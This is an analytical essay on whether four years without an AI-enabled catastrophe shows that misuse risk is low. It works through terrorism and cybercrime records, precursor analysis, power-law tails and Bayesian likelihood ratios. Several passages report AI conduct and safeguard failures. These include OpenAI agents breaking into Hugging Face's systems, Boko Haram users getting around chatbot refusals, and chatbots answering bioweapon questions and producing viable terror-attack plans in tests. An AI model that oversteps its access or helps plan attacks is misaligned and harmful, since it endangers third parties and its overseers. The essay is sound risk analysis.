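# Does the absence of AI-enabled catastrophes show that the risk of misuse is low?

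## The argument from a clean record and its premises

The argument from a clean record is that, since no one has yet used artificial intelligence (AI) to cause mass harm, the risk of such misuse is low. The public has had access to AI systems that write software and explain technical subjects since late 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and these systems have improved quickly. AI developers and biosecurity researchers have warned during this time that such systems could help a malicious person spread a dangerous pathogen or cripple important computer networks. No catastrophe of that kind has followed. Some analysts conclude that the warnings were exaggerated. Others reply that a few years without a catastrophe would be expected even if the danger is real.

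In its everyday form the argument takes a sentence. The pseudonymous blogger Gyges (2026), in *AI Isn’t That Dangerous*, wrote in late November 2026 that AI had been an essential tool of computer security for a little over six months and that "nothing very bad has happened." Martin Casado of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz had reasoned the same way two years earlier. Casado (2024), in *Base AI Policy on Evidence, Not Existential Angst*, recalled that many people had called GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, too dangerous to release, and observed that far more powerful models had since been in use for years "with minimal effects on the threat landscape." Written out as premises, the reasoning is:

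1. Capable AI has been widely available for years.
2. If capable AI made catastrophic misuse likely, we would have seen some by now.
3. We have seen none.
4. So the risk of catastrophic misuse is overstated.

The argument is a valid deduction if read strictly: if A then B, not B, therefore not A. But nearly everyone who defends premise 2 means that a dangerous technology would very probably produce a catastrophe within four years, not that it certainly would. With this weaker premise, the conclusion no longer follows necessarily. How much the absence of catastrophes should lower anyone's estimate of the risk depends on how surprising that absence would be if the risk were high, so most of the dispute is about premise 2.

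Premise 1 is also complicated, because the length of the trial depends on the capability in question. Chatbots have been public for four years, but Gyges dates the start of the trial for computer security to the spring of 2026, which makes it only six months long.

### What counts as catastrophic misuse

Whether premise 3 is true depends on how much harm counts as a catastrophe, since people have already used AI in smaller attacks. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act provide a usable threshold. Both laws address catastrophic risks, which *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) paraphrases as risks that contribute materially to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage. The FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress, would carry the same framework into federal law, according to the blogger thezvi in *AI #179 Part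 2*.

Two older attacks show roughly where the threshold lies. In 1995 the cult Aum Shinrikyo released the nerve agent sarin on the Tokyo subway, killing 14 people and severely injuring 50 others, according to Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*. That attack would cross the threshold, but the anthrax letters that killed five people in the United States in 2001 would not.

SB 53's money threshold counts property damage from a single incident, while most harm from cybercrime comes from many small incidents. Anterola and colleagues cite an estimate of about 500 billion dollars of cybercrime damage worldwide each year, with a range from 100 billion to one trillion. If AI added one percent to the central figure through many thousands of separate frauds, the extra damage would be five billion dollars a year. The record would still be clean, because a clean record means only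 that nobody has observed an event above the chosen threshold during the period.

Catastrophic misuse is defined by its cause as well as its size. It is the deliberate use of AI by people to cause harm above the threshold. *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026), an overview of ways AI could lead to very bad outcomes, separates scenarios in which humans misuse AI from those in which AI systems themselves disempower or harm people. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay that opposes drastic intervention, also treats accidents, misuse and misalignment (AI pursuing aims its makers did not intend) separately.

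The distinction between accidents and misuse determines which events count against the clean record. The faulty software update that knocked out airline computers in 2024 was an accident, because there was no attacker. In July 2026 AI agents run by OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company whose site hosts AI models for anyone to download. In *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (Forlini, 2026), an interview with the computer scientist, LeCun blames badly designed test environments and says that the agents were doing what people had asked of them. Others describe the same event as AI going rogue. On either description nobody set out to harm Hugging Face, so the break-in was not misuse and does not count against the clean record on misuse. For the same reason, a sceptic cannot treat the absence of a second such break-in, which Gyges mentions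 as a reassuring sign, as evidence about terrorists or criminals.

### Base rate, exposure, uplift and safeguards

Four terms recur in the dispute, and a simple model connects them. For each type of attack, Anterola and colleagues write the expected yearly harm as a product:

expected harm = attempts per year × chance that an attempt succeeds × harm per success

The harm from misuse can be estimated from three factors: the number of attackers, how competent they are, and how much damage a successful attack does. AI could increase any of them. The harm that AI adds is the difference between the estimate for a world with AI and the estimate for a world without it.

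The base rate is how often a kind of event has happened, per year or per attempt, before one considers any new factor. For biological terrorism it is very low. *To Forecast AI's Impact on Biosecurity, We Asked* counts one fatal attack since the 1980s, the anthrax letters. Steph Batalis, a researcher at Georgetown University, told Transformer that there have been fewer than a couple of dozen biological attacks in history, compared with a huge sample of successful and failed cyberattacks. A year without a catastrophic biological attack is therefore normal with or without AI, but serious computer intrusions are almost certain every year.

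Exposure is the amount of opportunity an event has had to occur, measured in years, serious attempts or some other stated unit. The choice of unit can greatly change how large the exposure seems. If millions of people used chatbots over four years but only two or three of them seriously tried to build a biological weapon, the exposure that matters is two or three attempts.

Uplift is the increase in an attacker's chance of success from using AI rather than other available tools, such as textbooks and search engines. Estimates of it conflict. Transformer describes a trial by the nonprofit Active Site in which 153 novices attempted five biology laboratory tasks, some with a leading language model from mid-2025 and some with the internet alone. Only 5 to 7 percent of either group completed the three core tasks, and the model made no significant difference. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of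 the AI developer Anthropic, cites the company's own tests of models from the same period. He wrote in *The Adolescence of Technology* that the models might be doubling or tripling the likelihood of success in several relevant areas, although tripling a very small chance still leaves a small chance. Active Site measured beginners' laboratory performance directly, so its result deserves more weight on that question, but newer models have since overtaken the models tested in both cases.

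A safeguard is a measure that blocks or detects misuse. AI developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, run separate programs that catch harmful answers, and watch accounts for suspicious activity. Other safeguards don't involve AI, such as checking orders for synthetic DNA against lists of dangerous sequences. Any of these safeguards can fail. *How to solve AI biosecurity* describes a *New York Times* investigation from April 2026, based on transcripts that scientists had shared, in which leading chatbots answered questions about biological weapons. A developer's safeguards are much less effective for open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, run and modify.

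### Three conclusions under one word

The word "overstated" in the final line of the argument can mean that nobody has shown the risk to be high, that the risk so far has been low, or that the risk will stay low. Each claim needs more support than the one before it, and people switch between them, often within a paragraph.

One can defend the claim that nobody has shown a high risk by criticising the evidence for it, for example by arguing that the scenarios are hypothetical or that success in a test does not carry over to a real laboratory. This defence hardly relies on the clean record. To claim that the risk has been low, one has to show that four years without a catastrophe would have been unlikely if the risk had been high. To claim that the risk will stay low, one also needs a reason to believe that future models, attackers and defences will resemble past ones. That is hard to establish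 for AI. According to Transformer, OpenAI described its model GPT-5.2 in December 2025 as "on the cusp" of helping novices cause severe biological harm. Even proof that the chatbots of 2023 were harmless would not settle much about the risk from a model like that or its successors.

Casado's essay moves from a modest claim to a stronger one. Most of it defends the modest claim that discussion of the new risks AI adds still rests on research questions and hypotheticals, so governments should study those risks before they regulate. That position is reasonable, and it does not depend on the risk being low. But a few lines later Casado writes that AI "appears to be tremendously safe," which is true only if the risk is low. Casado's evidence is that deepfakes had no meaningful effect on the 2024 US election and that self-driving cars and diagnostic systems perform well. Neither has much bearing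 on the risk of a rare, deliberate attack.

Gyges goes as far as forecasting that computer security is "almost out of the woods." Its reason is that an AI that can find a flaw for an attacker can also find it for the owner, and more people and money are at work on repair than on attack. That may be right, but it is a separate argument from the one based on a clean record. Gyges does not rely on the six quiet months, which would be too little evidence for the forecast, and its argument would be just as strong or weak if they had been eventful.

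### Who makes the argument, and how well

The essayist Rohit Krishnan offers more support for the argument. In *The AI vibe shift*, published in Freethink after OpenAI released GPT-5 in 2025, Krishnan points to a "lack of ill effects" over a year of constant releases. Many of the new models came from Chinese companies such as DeepSeek and Alibaba and had very limited safety training by the standards American policymakers had in mind in 2023, yet there were no "worldwide Pentagon hacks." This makes it harder to reply that only safeguards were holding attackers back, since weakly guarded models would then have been expected to lead to trouble. But Krishnan grants that nobody can prove the future safe, and concludes only that advanced technology does not inevitably lead to catastrophe, which few of the people Krishnan is arguing with would deny.

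Daniel Byman and V. S. Subrahmanian argue in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism*, a 2026 brief from the Washington think tank CSIS, that terrorist groups are conservative about technology. This is another reason the absence of AI-enabled catastrophes should not be surprising. A failed experiment wastes scarce money and can expose the whole network, while simple weapons work. Guns and several types of bombs accounted for over 80 percent of terrorist attacks in the last decade. Byman and Subrahmanian repeat the judgment that claims about AI and terrorism often reflect "speculative worst-case scenarios rather than demonstrated use." They expect AI to make attackers somewhat more competent without transforming what they do.

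This is the best version of the argument because it relies on more than the absence of catastrophes. Decades of evidence about how terrorists choose their weapons suggests that AI's effect is small, and the record since 2022 is consistent with that. Yet Byman and Subrahmanian do not conclude that the danger of catastrophe is negligible. "Small probabilities combined with catastrophic consequences justify sustained vigilance," they write. They see the bigger biological danger in cults and in individuals who want mass death for its own sake. Those people have no supporters to alienate, so the explanation for the absence of catastrophes is weakest for the most dangerous attackers.

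Officials have sometimes made statements that sound like this argument but concern a different fear. In August 2025 the White House adviser David Sacks declared that "Doomer narratives were wrong," but Axios' *David Sacks' "Goldilocks" scenario* (2025) explains that he was referring to the fear that a single AI model would come to dominate all the others. The failure of that prediction is not evidence about misuse.

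### Who rejects the inference

Amodei accepts most of the sceptics' facts and still rejects their conclusion. In the past, Amodei argues, the people able to make a biological weapon have rarely been the people who wanted to use one, and a sufficiently capable AI could lend the skill of a trained virologist to a disturbed loner. Amodei concedes that such people may lack the patience for months of work, or may find disease unappealing as a weapon, and calls this the best objection to the worry. Nor does Amodei expect attacks as soon as they become widely possible: "in fact, I would bet against that." The claim is that across millions of people and several years the risk of a major attack becomes serious. Someone who holds this view expected the last few years to be quiet, so the quiet can hardly refute it. (Casado's firm invests in technology companies and Amodei runs one, so neither is a disinterested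 witness.)

Klempner (2026) writes in *Artificial Intelligence and Extremist Capability* that mass-casualty attacks have historically been "more constrained by extremists' capability than by their motivation." If so, the past rate of attacks reflects an obstacle that AI may be removing, and it is a poor guide to future risk. Batalis doubts Klempner's claim. American universities award nearly 10,000 doctorates in the biological and biomedical sciences each year, according to Transformer, yet biological attacks remain extremely rare. Whether capability or motivation is scarcer is probably the deepest disagreement between the two camps. The clean record cannot settle it, because a shortage of either would produce the same record.

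Some people who worry about AI misuse have estimated the risk, and their estimates imply that a catastrophe is unlikely in any given year. In a survey of 272 researchers reported by Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), respondents gave a 12 percent chance that AI-enabled weapons and mass-harm capabilities would produce a catastrophic outcome by 2030. That is alarming, but it also means they thought 2030 would very likely arrive without one. *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released* estimates that open-weight models with dangerous biological capabilities would raise the chance of a pandemic as lethal as COVID-19 by somewhat more than 0.1 percent per year. The post puts COVID-19's toll at around 30 million deaths, so even 0.1 percent comes to 30,000 expected deaths a year, although almost every year would pass without such an attack.

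### What premise 2 takes for granted

The sentence "we would have seen some by now" is true only if four other things are.

1. There has been enough exposure. Enough people must have made serious attempts, with AI good enough to help them, for at least one success to be likely. The number of chatbot users is no substitute for the number of attackers.
2. There has been enough time. An attacker has to learn what a new model can do, decide to use it, and then prepare. Amodei imagines AI guiding someone through a biological project over weeks or months, and the clock starts only when a sufficiently capable model becomes available.
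3. Attacks are visible. Somebody must notice the attack and also recognise that AI contributed to it. A bombing is hard to miss, but a thief or a spy inside a computer network may prefer that nobody ever finds out, and help with planning may leave no trace that investigators can find.
4. Nothing else accounts for the quiet. If model refusals, DNA screening or police work have been stopping attackers, then the clean record is partly a measure of those efforts, and it would not survive their removal.

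## What has happened so far, and what smaller attacks say about larger ones

Premise 3, that we have seen no catastrophe, appears true from public sources. No documented attack up to early December 2026 both crossed the threshold (more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than one billion dollars of damage) and had AI as a known material cause.

Attacks of that size did happen during these years. A criminal attack on Change Healthcare, an American medical payments company, in February 2024 cost its owner about three billion dollars. The 2025 attack on the carmaker Jaguar Land Rover cost the British economy an estimated £1.9 billion. Gunmen killed more than 140 people at the Crocus City Hall near Moscow in March 2024. Nobody has shown publicly that AI mattered in any of these attacks, and the Change Healthcare intruders used stolen credentials on a login page that didn't require a second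 proof of identity. So investigators have traced no catastrophe to AI, which is a narrower claim than saying AI has contributed to none. Even the narrower claim could already be wrong, because of the insurgency in northeast Nigeria or the wave of computer intrusions in autumn 2026.

### Deadly attacks and foiled plots

On 1 January 2025 a soldier blew up a Tesla Cybertruck outside a hotel in Las Vegas. The soldier died and seven other people suffered minor injuries. *Overlooking the obvious*, a Breaking Defense opinion piece on AI and conventional terrorism, reports that police called it the first known case of someone using ChatGPT to help build an explosive device. OpenAI said at the time that the chatbot had supplied information already available on the internet. If that is right, ChatGPT probably helped the soldier only slightly more than a search engine would have.

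Other cases vary in how much AI contributed. Breaking Defense also reports that a school shooter in Canada allegedly consulted ChatGPT before a deadly attack in February 2026. The German broadcaster DW reports that a 16-year-old stabbed classmates at a school in Pirkkala, Finland, in May 2025 after writing a manifesto with ChatGPT's help. The Finnish case hardly counts as AI-enabled violence, because help with a manifesto does not make an attack more likely to succeed.

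The broadest public count comes from Tech Against Terrorism, a London non-profit. Its *AI TERRORISM BLIND SPOT* (2026) reports more than 30 public cases of terrorism, extremism or mass violence in which AI acted as an operational assistant, and links them to more than 70 deaths, an average of a little over two per case. The organisation gives only the total number of deaths, so there could be one very large event among many small ones, but no such event has come to light.

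Foiled plots are harder to interpret as evidence. *“Tell me how to make a bomb”* (2026), from the International Centre for Counter-Terrorism in The Hague, reports at least eleven plots involving generative AI in Europe and North America since the start of 2025. In one of the latest, Canadian police arrested a Montreal teenager in August 2026 on suspicion of planning a school attack, and alleged that AI had played a part in the planning. Such counts will rise as chatbots become as common as search engines, because more plotters will have used one, whether or not it helped them.

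Tests of chatbots should be counted separately from actual attacks, because they are evidence about what a terrorist could get from the models, not about what terrorists have done. In November 2026 the US Government Accountability Office reported that four leading chatbots had produced viable plans for terrorist attacks when its investigators asked. *Terrorists Aren't Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up* (Juelich, 2026) cites this result as a sign that Washington is slowly starting to recognize the risk.

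### Boko Haram

The most detailed testimony about AI in armed attacks comes from Nigeria. In summer 2025 and early 2026, Antonia Juelich, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, held 57 face-to-face interviews with 27 former members of Boko Haram, a jihadist movement whose insurgency has killed about 43,000 people. Most of the AI use the former members describe dates from 2024, according to ASIS International's *Terrorist Groups Use AI as a Battle Consultant*.

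Former members of both main factions said that their groups had used commercial chatbots before, during and after operations. HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks* reports that the groups used them to identify and repair captured weapons, improve explosive devices, adjust tactics and review what had gone wrong. One fighter recalled his group sending 200 men on an operation and losing 60, and said that AI had helped the group learn that 20 men were sometimes enough.

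Operatives linked to Islamic State came to the camps between 2023 and 2025 to train selected commanders, and 30 to 50 people attended one session. Both factions set up units of five to 20 people to put questions to the models and pass the answers up the chain of command. When a model refused, trained users had ways around the refusal or tried a different model.

Juelich does not measure how much difference AI made, and HSToday notes that the study does not claim AI made otherwise impossible attacks possible. The report refers to the combined effect of several improvements when it describes complex operations, in a sentence quoted by ASIS International, as "impossible with any single enhancement alone." This leaves open whether the group could have managed them without AI. The interviewees may also have misremembered or boasted. Ordinary fighters generally could not use the tools, so some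 interviewees must have known about the advice secondhand. However, members of two rival factions, trained through different contacts, told similar stories.

Boko Haram was killing more than 50 people in single attacks long before ChatGPT existed. If it has done so again since 2024 and used AI at some point in the planning, premise 3 depends on whether the AI contributed materially, which nobody outside the group can tell. The study does undermine the idea that terrorist use of AI is hypothetical. Daniel Byman's CSIS brief repeated the judgment that claims about such use often reflect speculation, but he introduced Juelich's article in Lawfare by writing that Boko Haram had used AI to "make itself more deadly."

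### Routine crime and the intrusions of autumn 2026

AI is now common in computer crime. IBM's yearly study of breach costs (2026) found that one in four malicious data breaches was AI-enabled, up 56 percent from the year before. These breaches cost an average of $6 million, about $1 million more than the average for all breaches. IBM has a commercial interest in these findings because it sells security services, and the higher average may only mean that attackers who use AI choose richer victims. Even at $6 million each, it would take about 170 AI-enabled breaches to reach a total of $1 billion.

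The best evidence that little had changed up to early 2026 comes from criminals' conversations. Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026), in *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?*, drew on a collection of more than 100 million posts and chat messages from underground forums, covering over 15 years. They expected to find something between two extremes, one in which AI agents package a whole criminal gang's work into a product that one person can run, and one in which chatbots let more people into the business but leave it much as it was.

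They found little disruption of either kind. Skilled criminals used AI much as other programmers do, to check errors and write routine code. Beginners got little from it, because ready-made attack scripts already circulate and are easier to use. AI had made the most difference in areas that were already highly automated, such as fake social media accounts, manipulation of search results and some romance scams. Hughes and colleagues describe the earlier literature as largely speculative and caution against treating case studies from security companies and the security press as objective evidence, because there are incentives to present a small experiment as a major trend. Their own study covers the open underground but not states or serious organised crime, and it does not cover developments since it appeared in March 2026.

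That autumn, officials went from warning of a rise in attacks to reporting one. On 3 November the head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warned of an "unprecedented rise" in incidents to come, though experts had not yet seen attackers exploit more flaws to match the number being found (Martin, 2026, *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). Three weeks later the NCSC said it had observed "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*). At the end of the month the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) said it had responded to "numerous incidents" at federal agencies, state and local governments and operators of critical infrastructure. On 5 December the FBI said AI-enabled campaigns had been hitting critical infrastructure sectors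 worldwide since at least October (Skinner, 2026, *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government*).

The agencies describe attacks that are faster and more numerous, but not new in kind. The attackers use frameworks such as ARTEX, in which AI agents carry out the stages of an intrusion with little human direction. CISA's *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026) states that these frameworks change neither the techniques attackers use nor the weaknesses they target. The NCSC added that basic good practice would have prevented nearly everything it had seen, and that the attacks are noisy and therefore easy to detect, at least for now. In one possible exception, Amazon says that Chinese hackers used one of these frameworks to find a previously unknown flaw while breaking into Asian universities, according to *CISA responding to ‘numerous’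 AI attacks on federal, state agencies* (Greig, 2026).

Hughes and colleagues also concluded that AI was intensifying an existing business and had not disrupted it. Their main disagreement with the FBI is over skill. They found that beginners gained little, while the FBI says that ARTEX lets people with "minimal technical expertise" run complex operations against many targets at once. Both could be right about their own period, since the forum data predate the wave. The agencies are the better guide to the months since September, but they have published few numbers. Constantin (2026), in *FBI says ARTEX shows a shift to 'largely automated cyberattacks'*, points out that CISA declined to say how many federal agencies had suffered breaches and that the FBI's notice names no victims.

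No agency has published a damage total for the autumn wave. Greig lists breaches at the US departments of Defense, Treasury, Transportation, Justice and Agriculture, among others, without saying which of them involved AI, and reports that incident response firms were seeing 30 to 100 percent more breaches than a year earlier. The combined cost of the AI-assisted breaches could well exceed one billion dollars. But SB 53's money threshold applies to a single incident, so much depends on whether one group's campaign against 200 organisations counts as one incident or 200. It would usually be counted as 200, which leaves no AI-enabled catastrophe on record.

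### Precursors

None of this amounts to a catastrophe, but the smaller events may be evidence about the chance of one. Nuclear engineers have a method for a similar problem. Reactor meltdowns are too rare for engineers to estimate their probability by counting them, but valves often stick and pumps often fail.

Since 1979 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has run a programme that studies such lesser events as precursors, meaning events that complete some of the steps a severe accident would need. Analysts take an actual failure, enter it into a model of the plant as something that has already happened, and calculate the probability that the remaining defences would also have failed and let the core be damaged. An event counts as a precursor if this probability is at least one in a million, and as a significant one if it is at least one in a thousand. Adding up the probabilities gives a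 rough estimate of how many accidents the period should have produced:

expected accidents ≈ p₁ + p₂ + p₃ + … + pₙ

Suppose that reactors run for a combined 1,000 years without an accident but have 50 precursors, each of which had a one in a thousand chance of becoming an accident. Adding those chances gives 0.05 expected accidents, or one for every 20,000 years of operation. Someone who knew only that there had been no accidents could not have distinguished that design from one ten times as dangerous.

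The case that established the method's reputation began in September 1977 at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio. A relief valve stuck open, and the operators misread their instruments and cut back the emergency cooling water. The reactor was running at low power and they found the fault in about 20 minutes, so the incident did little harm. Eighteen months later, a valve of the same type stuck open at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, the operators made the same mistake, and about half the core melted.

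Terrorism has also had a precursor event comparable to the one at Davis-Besse. In June 1994, nine months before the Tokyo subway attack, Aum Shinrikyo released sarin in the city of Matsumoto and killed seven people. Police suspected a local man whose wife was among the victims. The cult had already made sarin, transported it and killed with it, so few steps remained before it could carry out the Tokyo attack.

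The expected number of catastrophes from AI misuse is the sum of each plot's chance of causing one, but those chances are hard to estimate. If each of the eleven plots that ICCT counted had a 1% chance of killing more than 50 people, the expected number would be 0.11. If the chance were one in ten thousand, it would be 0.0011. Engineers can calculate how often a backup pump fails to start, but there is no comparable model for attackers, who adapt to whatever stopped previous attacks.

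Even without numbers, we can judge an incident by how many steps toward a larger attack it completed. By this standard the autumn intrusions are serious. Greig reports that Canadian officials dealt with cases in which attackers gained privileged access to a target's cloud systems less than three hours after choosing it. An intruder with that kind of access at a power company has done much of the work needed for a destructive attack. The intruder would still need the ability to do lasting damage from there and the desire to do it, and most criminals would rather make money. No attacker in the incidents described above completed a step specific to making or spreading a pathogen.

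### From small attacks to large ones

Another approach is to study the sizes of all past attacks together, rather than one event at a time as in precursor analysis. In many kinds of human conflict, these sizes have a heavy tail, meaning that large events are rare but far more common than they would be if sizes clustered around an average, as people's heights do. In the simplest version, a power law, events become rarer by the same factor each time size doubles.

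Aaron Clauset and Ryan Woodard used this regularity in *Estimating the Historical and Future Probabilities of Large Terrorist Events* (2013) to ask whether the attacks of 11 September 2001 were a freak. Their database held 13,274 deadly terrorist attacks worldwide between 1968 and 2007. The power law fitted the 994 attacks that killed at least ten people, with an exponent of about 2.4. This means that the share of those attacks killing at least *x* people is roughly

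(x / 10)^−1.4

so that a tenfold increase in deaths makes an attack about 25 times rarer. Applied to the 994 attacks, the formula gives these figures:

| Deaths in one attack | Share of attacks with 10 or more deaths | Number expected among 994 |
|---|---|---|
| More than 50 | 1 in 10 | about 100 |
| 100 or more | 1 in 25 | 40 |
| 1,000 or more | 1 in 630 | 1.6 |
| 2,749 or more (the World Trade Center) | 1 in 2,600 | 0.4 |

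An expected number of 0.4 means about a one in three chance of at least one such attack over the period. But a single fitted line is an unreliable guide to the probability of the largest attacks, because a handful of them can tilt it. Clauset and Woodard therefore drew thousands of random resamples from their data, refitted the tail each time and recalculated the chance. They also tried two other distributions, whose tails fall off faster. Across the three distributions, the estimated chance of at least one attack as large as 9/11 was between 11 and 35 percent. The result held when they used only data up to 1998, before 9/11.

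So an attack nearly six times larger than any before it was not an outlier, and careful study of smaller attacks could have shown that it was possible. Clauset and Woodard also estimated that, if attacks continued at the same rate, there was a roughly 20 to 50 percent chance of another that size between 2012 and 2021. None occurred, although Islamic State killed well over a thousand captured cadets near Tikrit in 2014. One decade without such an attack does not refute the forecast, because even its upper estimate left a roughly 50 percent chance that none would occur.

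In the database, about one deadly attack in 130 killed more than 50 people. If all of the roughly 30 AI-assisted cases in Tech Against Terrorism's count had been deadly and had followed this historical pattern, the chance that at least one killed more than 50 people would have been about 20 percent. The real chance was lower, since many of the 30 probably killed nobody. The absence of such a large attack among them is therefore what we would expect from ordinary terrorism, with or without help from AI.

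All of this assumes that future attacks come from the same distribution as past ones, and AI might change that in two ways. It might only increase the number of attacks, in which case large ones would increase in proportion and a rise in small ones would give warning. Or it might make the tail heavier by helping moderately capable attackers do what only the most capable could do before. If the exponent fell from 2.4 to 2.2, then among attacks that kill at least ten people, those with more than 50 deaths would become about 40 percent more common, and those on the scale of 9/11 would become three times as common. Analysts could easily miss the 40 percent increase because there are few attacks to count, and they could not observe the threefold increase until it was too late.

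An article in Breaking Defense argues for something like the heavier tail. It compares the Oklahoma City bombing of 1995, which killed 168 people, with the Boston Marathon bombing of 2013, which killed far fewer with crude devices. It also compares two attacks from 2015, the San Bernardino shooting, which killed 14 people, and the Islamic State attack in Paris, which killed 130. The article attributes most of the difference within each pair to knowledge, planning and logistics, which AI can help with. Four chosen attacks can't establish that, and the Paris team also had many more men. For computer crime, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) modelled nine kinds of attack in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* and found that AI raised the expected harm in seven of them. The number of attackers, the number of attempts, the chance of success and the damage per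 attack all contributed. If damage per attack is growing, a count of incidents will understate the growth in harm. But the study's figures are estimates by experts and by language models standing in for experts, and Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions.

### Bombs are poor predictors of germs

A bigger problem is that Clauset and Woodard used a database made up overwhelmingly of bombings and shootings. They modeled different types of weapon separately, and the overall estimate held up, but there were too few biological attacks for anyone to learn much about their tail. The toll of a bomb also depends on who is nearby, whereas the toll of a pathogen that spreads from person to person depends on transmission, and could exceed that of every terrorist attack in history combined.

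The skills differ as well. Aum Shinrikyo is an unusually clear example because it tried both chemical and biological weapons, with the same money and the same wish to kill. It killed people with sarin, but when it sprayed anthrax from a Tokyo rooftop in 1993, it used a harmless vaccine strain and nobody fell ill.

The small toll of AI-assisted bombings is therefore not evidence that AI-assisted pandemics are unlikely, nor is the Las Vegas bomb an early sign of one. Terrorism with chemical and biological weapons has its own record, which has been very sparse since 2001.

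Yet the two kinds of attack share some early steps. An attacker of either kind must think of asking an AI for help, get past its refusals, and trust the answers enough to act on them. Boko Haram has done all three. Some former members told Juelich that they were open to mass-casualty weapons, although the group's use of AI has stayed conventional, according to HSToday. Her study therefore gives evidence about violent groups' demand for AI and how well safeguards held in 2024, but almost none about whether a chatbot can make up for missing laboratory skill, which is where Aum failed.

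### How people read a near miss

People tend to find near misses comforting, as Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley showed in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* (2008). In one experiment, participants judged the manager of an unmanned space mission. Some read that the mission had succeeded, some that it had failed because of a problem the manager had neglected, and some that the same problem had been present but luck had saved the mission. The lucky manager's decisions were no better than those of the manager whose mission failed, but participants rated the lucky manager much more like the successful one.

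In another experiment, participants drove a simulated rover on Mars and had to decide whether to keep going when a dust storm threatened. Those who learned that earlier drives through such weather had ended without damage chose to drive on more often than those who didn't know this. The stated odds of failure were the same for both groups. The near misses made those odds feel less dangerous, though participants did not come to think that failure was less likely.

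Later work by Tinsley, Dillon and Matthew Cronin found that this effect depends on how the event is described. People take fewer precautions after hearing about a disaster that did not happen, but more after hearing about one that almost happened. The NCSC's remark that good practice would have prevented nearly all the attacks it saw can be taken to mean either that the defences work or that a great many organisations have not put them in place.

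A person can find the record reassuring without having fallen for an illusion. Dillon and Tinsley told their participants that luck had saved the mission, but nobody tells observers of a real plot whether luck stopped it. If police caught the Montreal suspect through a tip from someone close to the teenager, for instance, the arrest is some evidence that such plots tend to leak. If another plotter fails only because a detonator was faulty, the next one may succeed. A count of foiled plots includes both kinds of failure, and the public usually learns too little to tell them apart.

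## How much a run without events can show

Apart from those smaller attacks, the record consists of about four years in which widely available AI led to no known catastrophe. If a catastrophe is more likely in a dangerous world than in a safe one, a period without one is more likely in a safe world, and is therefore evidence that the world is safe. The maxim that absence of evidence is not evidence of absence, which people sometimes quote to dismiss this record, is thus false as a general rule. It is right only in that the evidence may be very weak.

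In *Absence of Evidence and Evidence of Absence* (2009), the philosopher Elliott Sober assesses evidence by comparing how probable an observation is under each of two rival hypotheses. The further apart the two probabilities are, the stronger the evidence. Suppose someone hauls in a net and finds no small fish. If the mesh was fine and the net swept the whole lake, there are probably no small fish to catch. If the holes were ten inches wide, as in an example that goes back to the astronomer Arthur Eddington, the net would have come up without small fish whether or not the lake had any, so the catch is no evidence that they are absent.

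In another of Sober's examples, finding a fossil intermediate between two species is strong evidence that they share an ancestor, but failing to find one is weak evidence that they don't, because few animals leave fossils and people dig up only some of those. Similarly, a year without a rare catastrophe should lower a reasonable person's estimate of the risk slightly, by much less than a catastrophe would raise it.

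Disasters that kill everyone pose a special problem, since nobody would be left to record them. This problem hardly matters at a threshold of 50 deaths, because almost everyone would survive such an attack and could count it.

### A likelihood ratio for quiet years

To see how strong the evidence is, suppose that catastrophes happen independently of one another at a constant average rate of *r* per year. Divide each year into *n* short intervals. The chance of a catastrophe in any one interval is about *r/n*, so the chance of getting through *t* years without one is

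(1 − r/n)^(nt)

As the intervals get shorter, the chance of no catastrophe in t years approaches exp(−rt), where r is the average number of catastrophes a year and exp(x) means about 2.718 raised to the power x. At a rate of one catastrophe a year, the chance of four years without one is exp(−4), or 1.8 percent.

Now take two views of the risk, one with a low rate *a* and one with a higher rate *b*. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the clean record on the first view divided by its probability on the second:

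exp(−at) / exp(−bt) = exp((b − a)t)

The strength of the evidence is the probability of the quiet period under the low rate divided by its probability under the high rate. This ratio depends only on the length of the period and the difference between the two rates. The updated odds in favour of the low rate are the prior odds multiplied by this ratio.

As an example, let the low rate be 0.3 percent a year, or about one catastrophe in 330 years, and start by giving each view a probability of 50 percent. If the rival view is one catastrophe a year, the ratio after four quiet years is exp(0.997 × 4), which is about 54. The odds go from even to 54 to 1, and belief in the high rate falls to about 2 percent. The result is very different when the rival view is less extreme:

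| Higher rate | Chance of four quiet years | Likelihood ratio in favour of 0.3% a year | Belief in the higher rate afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| One a year | 1.8% | 54 | 2% |
| One every two years | 14% | 7.3 | 12% |
| One a decade | 67% | 1.5 | 40% |
| 1.5% a year | 94% | 1.05 | 49% |

The absence of AI-enabled catastrophes so far is therefore strong evidence against a rate of one a year. It is only weak evidence against a rate of one a decade, and almost no evidence against a yearly risk of 1.5 percent, even though that is five times the low rate of 0.3 percent.

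Most people are weighing more than two views. Consider someone who began by giving equal weight to rates of one event a year, one a decade and 0.3 percent a year. The average of the three rates is 37 percent a year. After four quiet years, the weights become about 1, 40 and 59 percent, and the average falls to 5 percent a year. The drop is large and justified, but 5 percent is still far above 0.3 percent. Three quarters of it comes from the one-a-decade view, because four quiet years are only weak evidence against that view. Evidence against the most alarming view therefore does not show that the least alarming one is right, since the view in between remains plausible.

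A single catastrophe would change the same person's estimate much more. It would favour a rate of one a decade over a rate of 0.3 percent a year by about 33 to 1, because the first rate is about 33 times higher. Around 36 years without another catastrophe would then bring the odds back to where they started.

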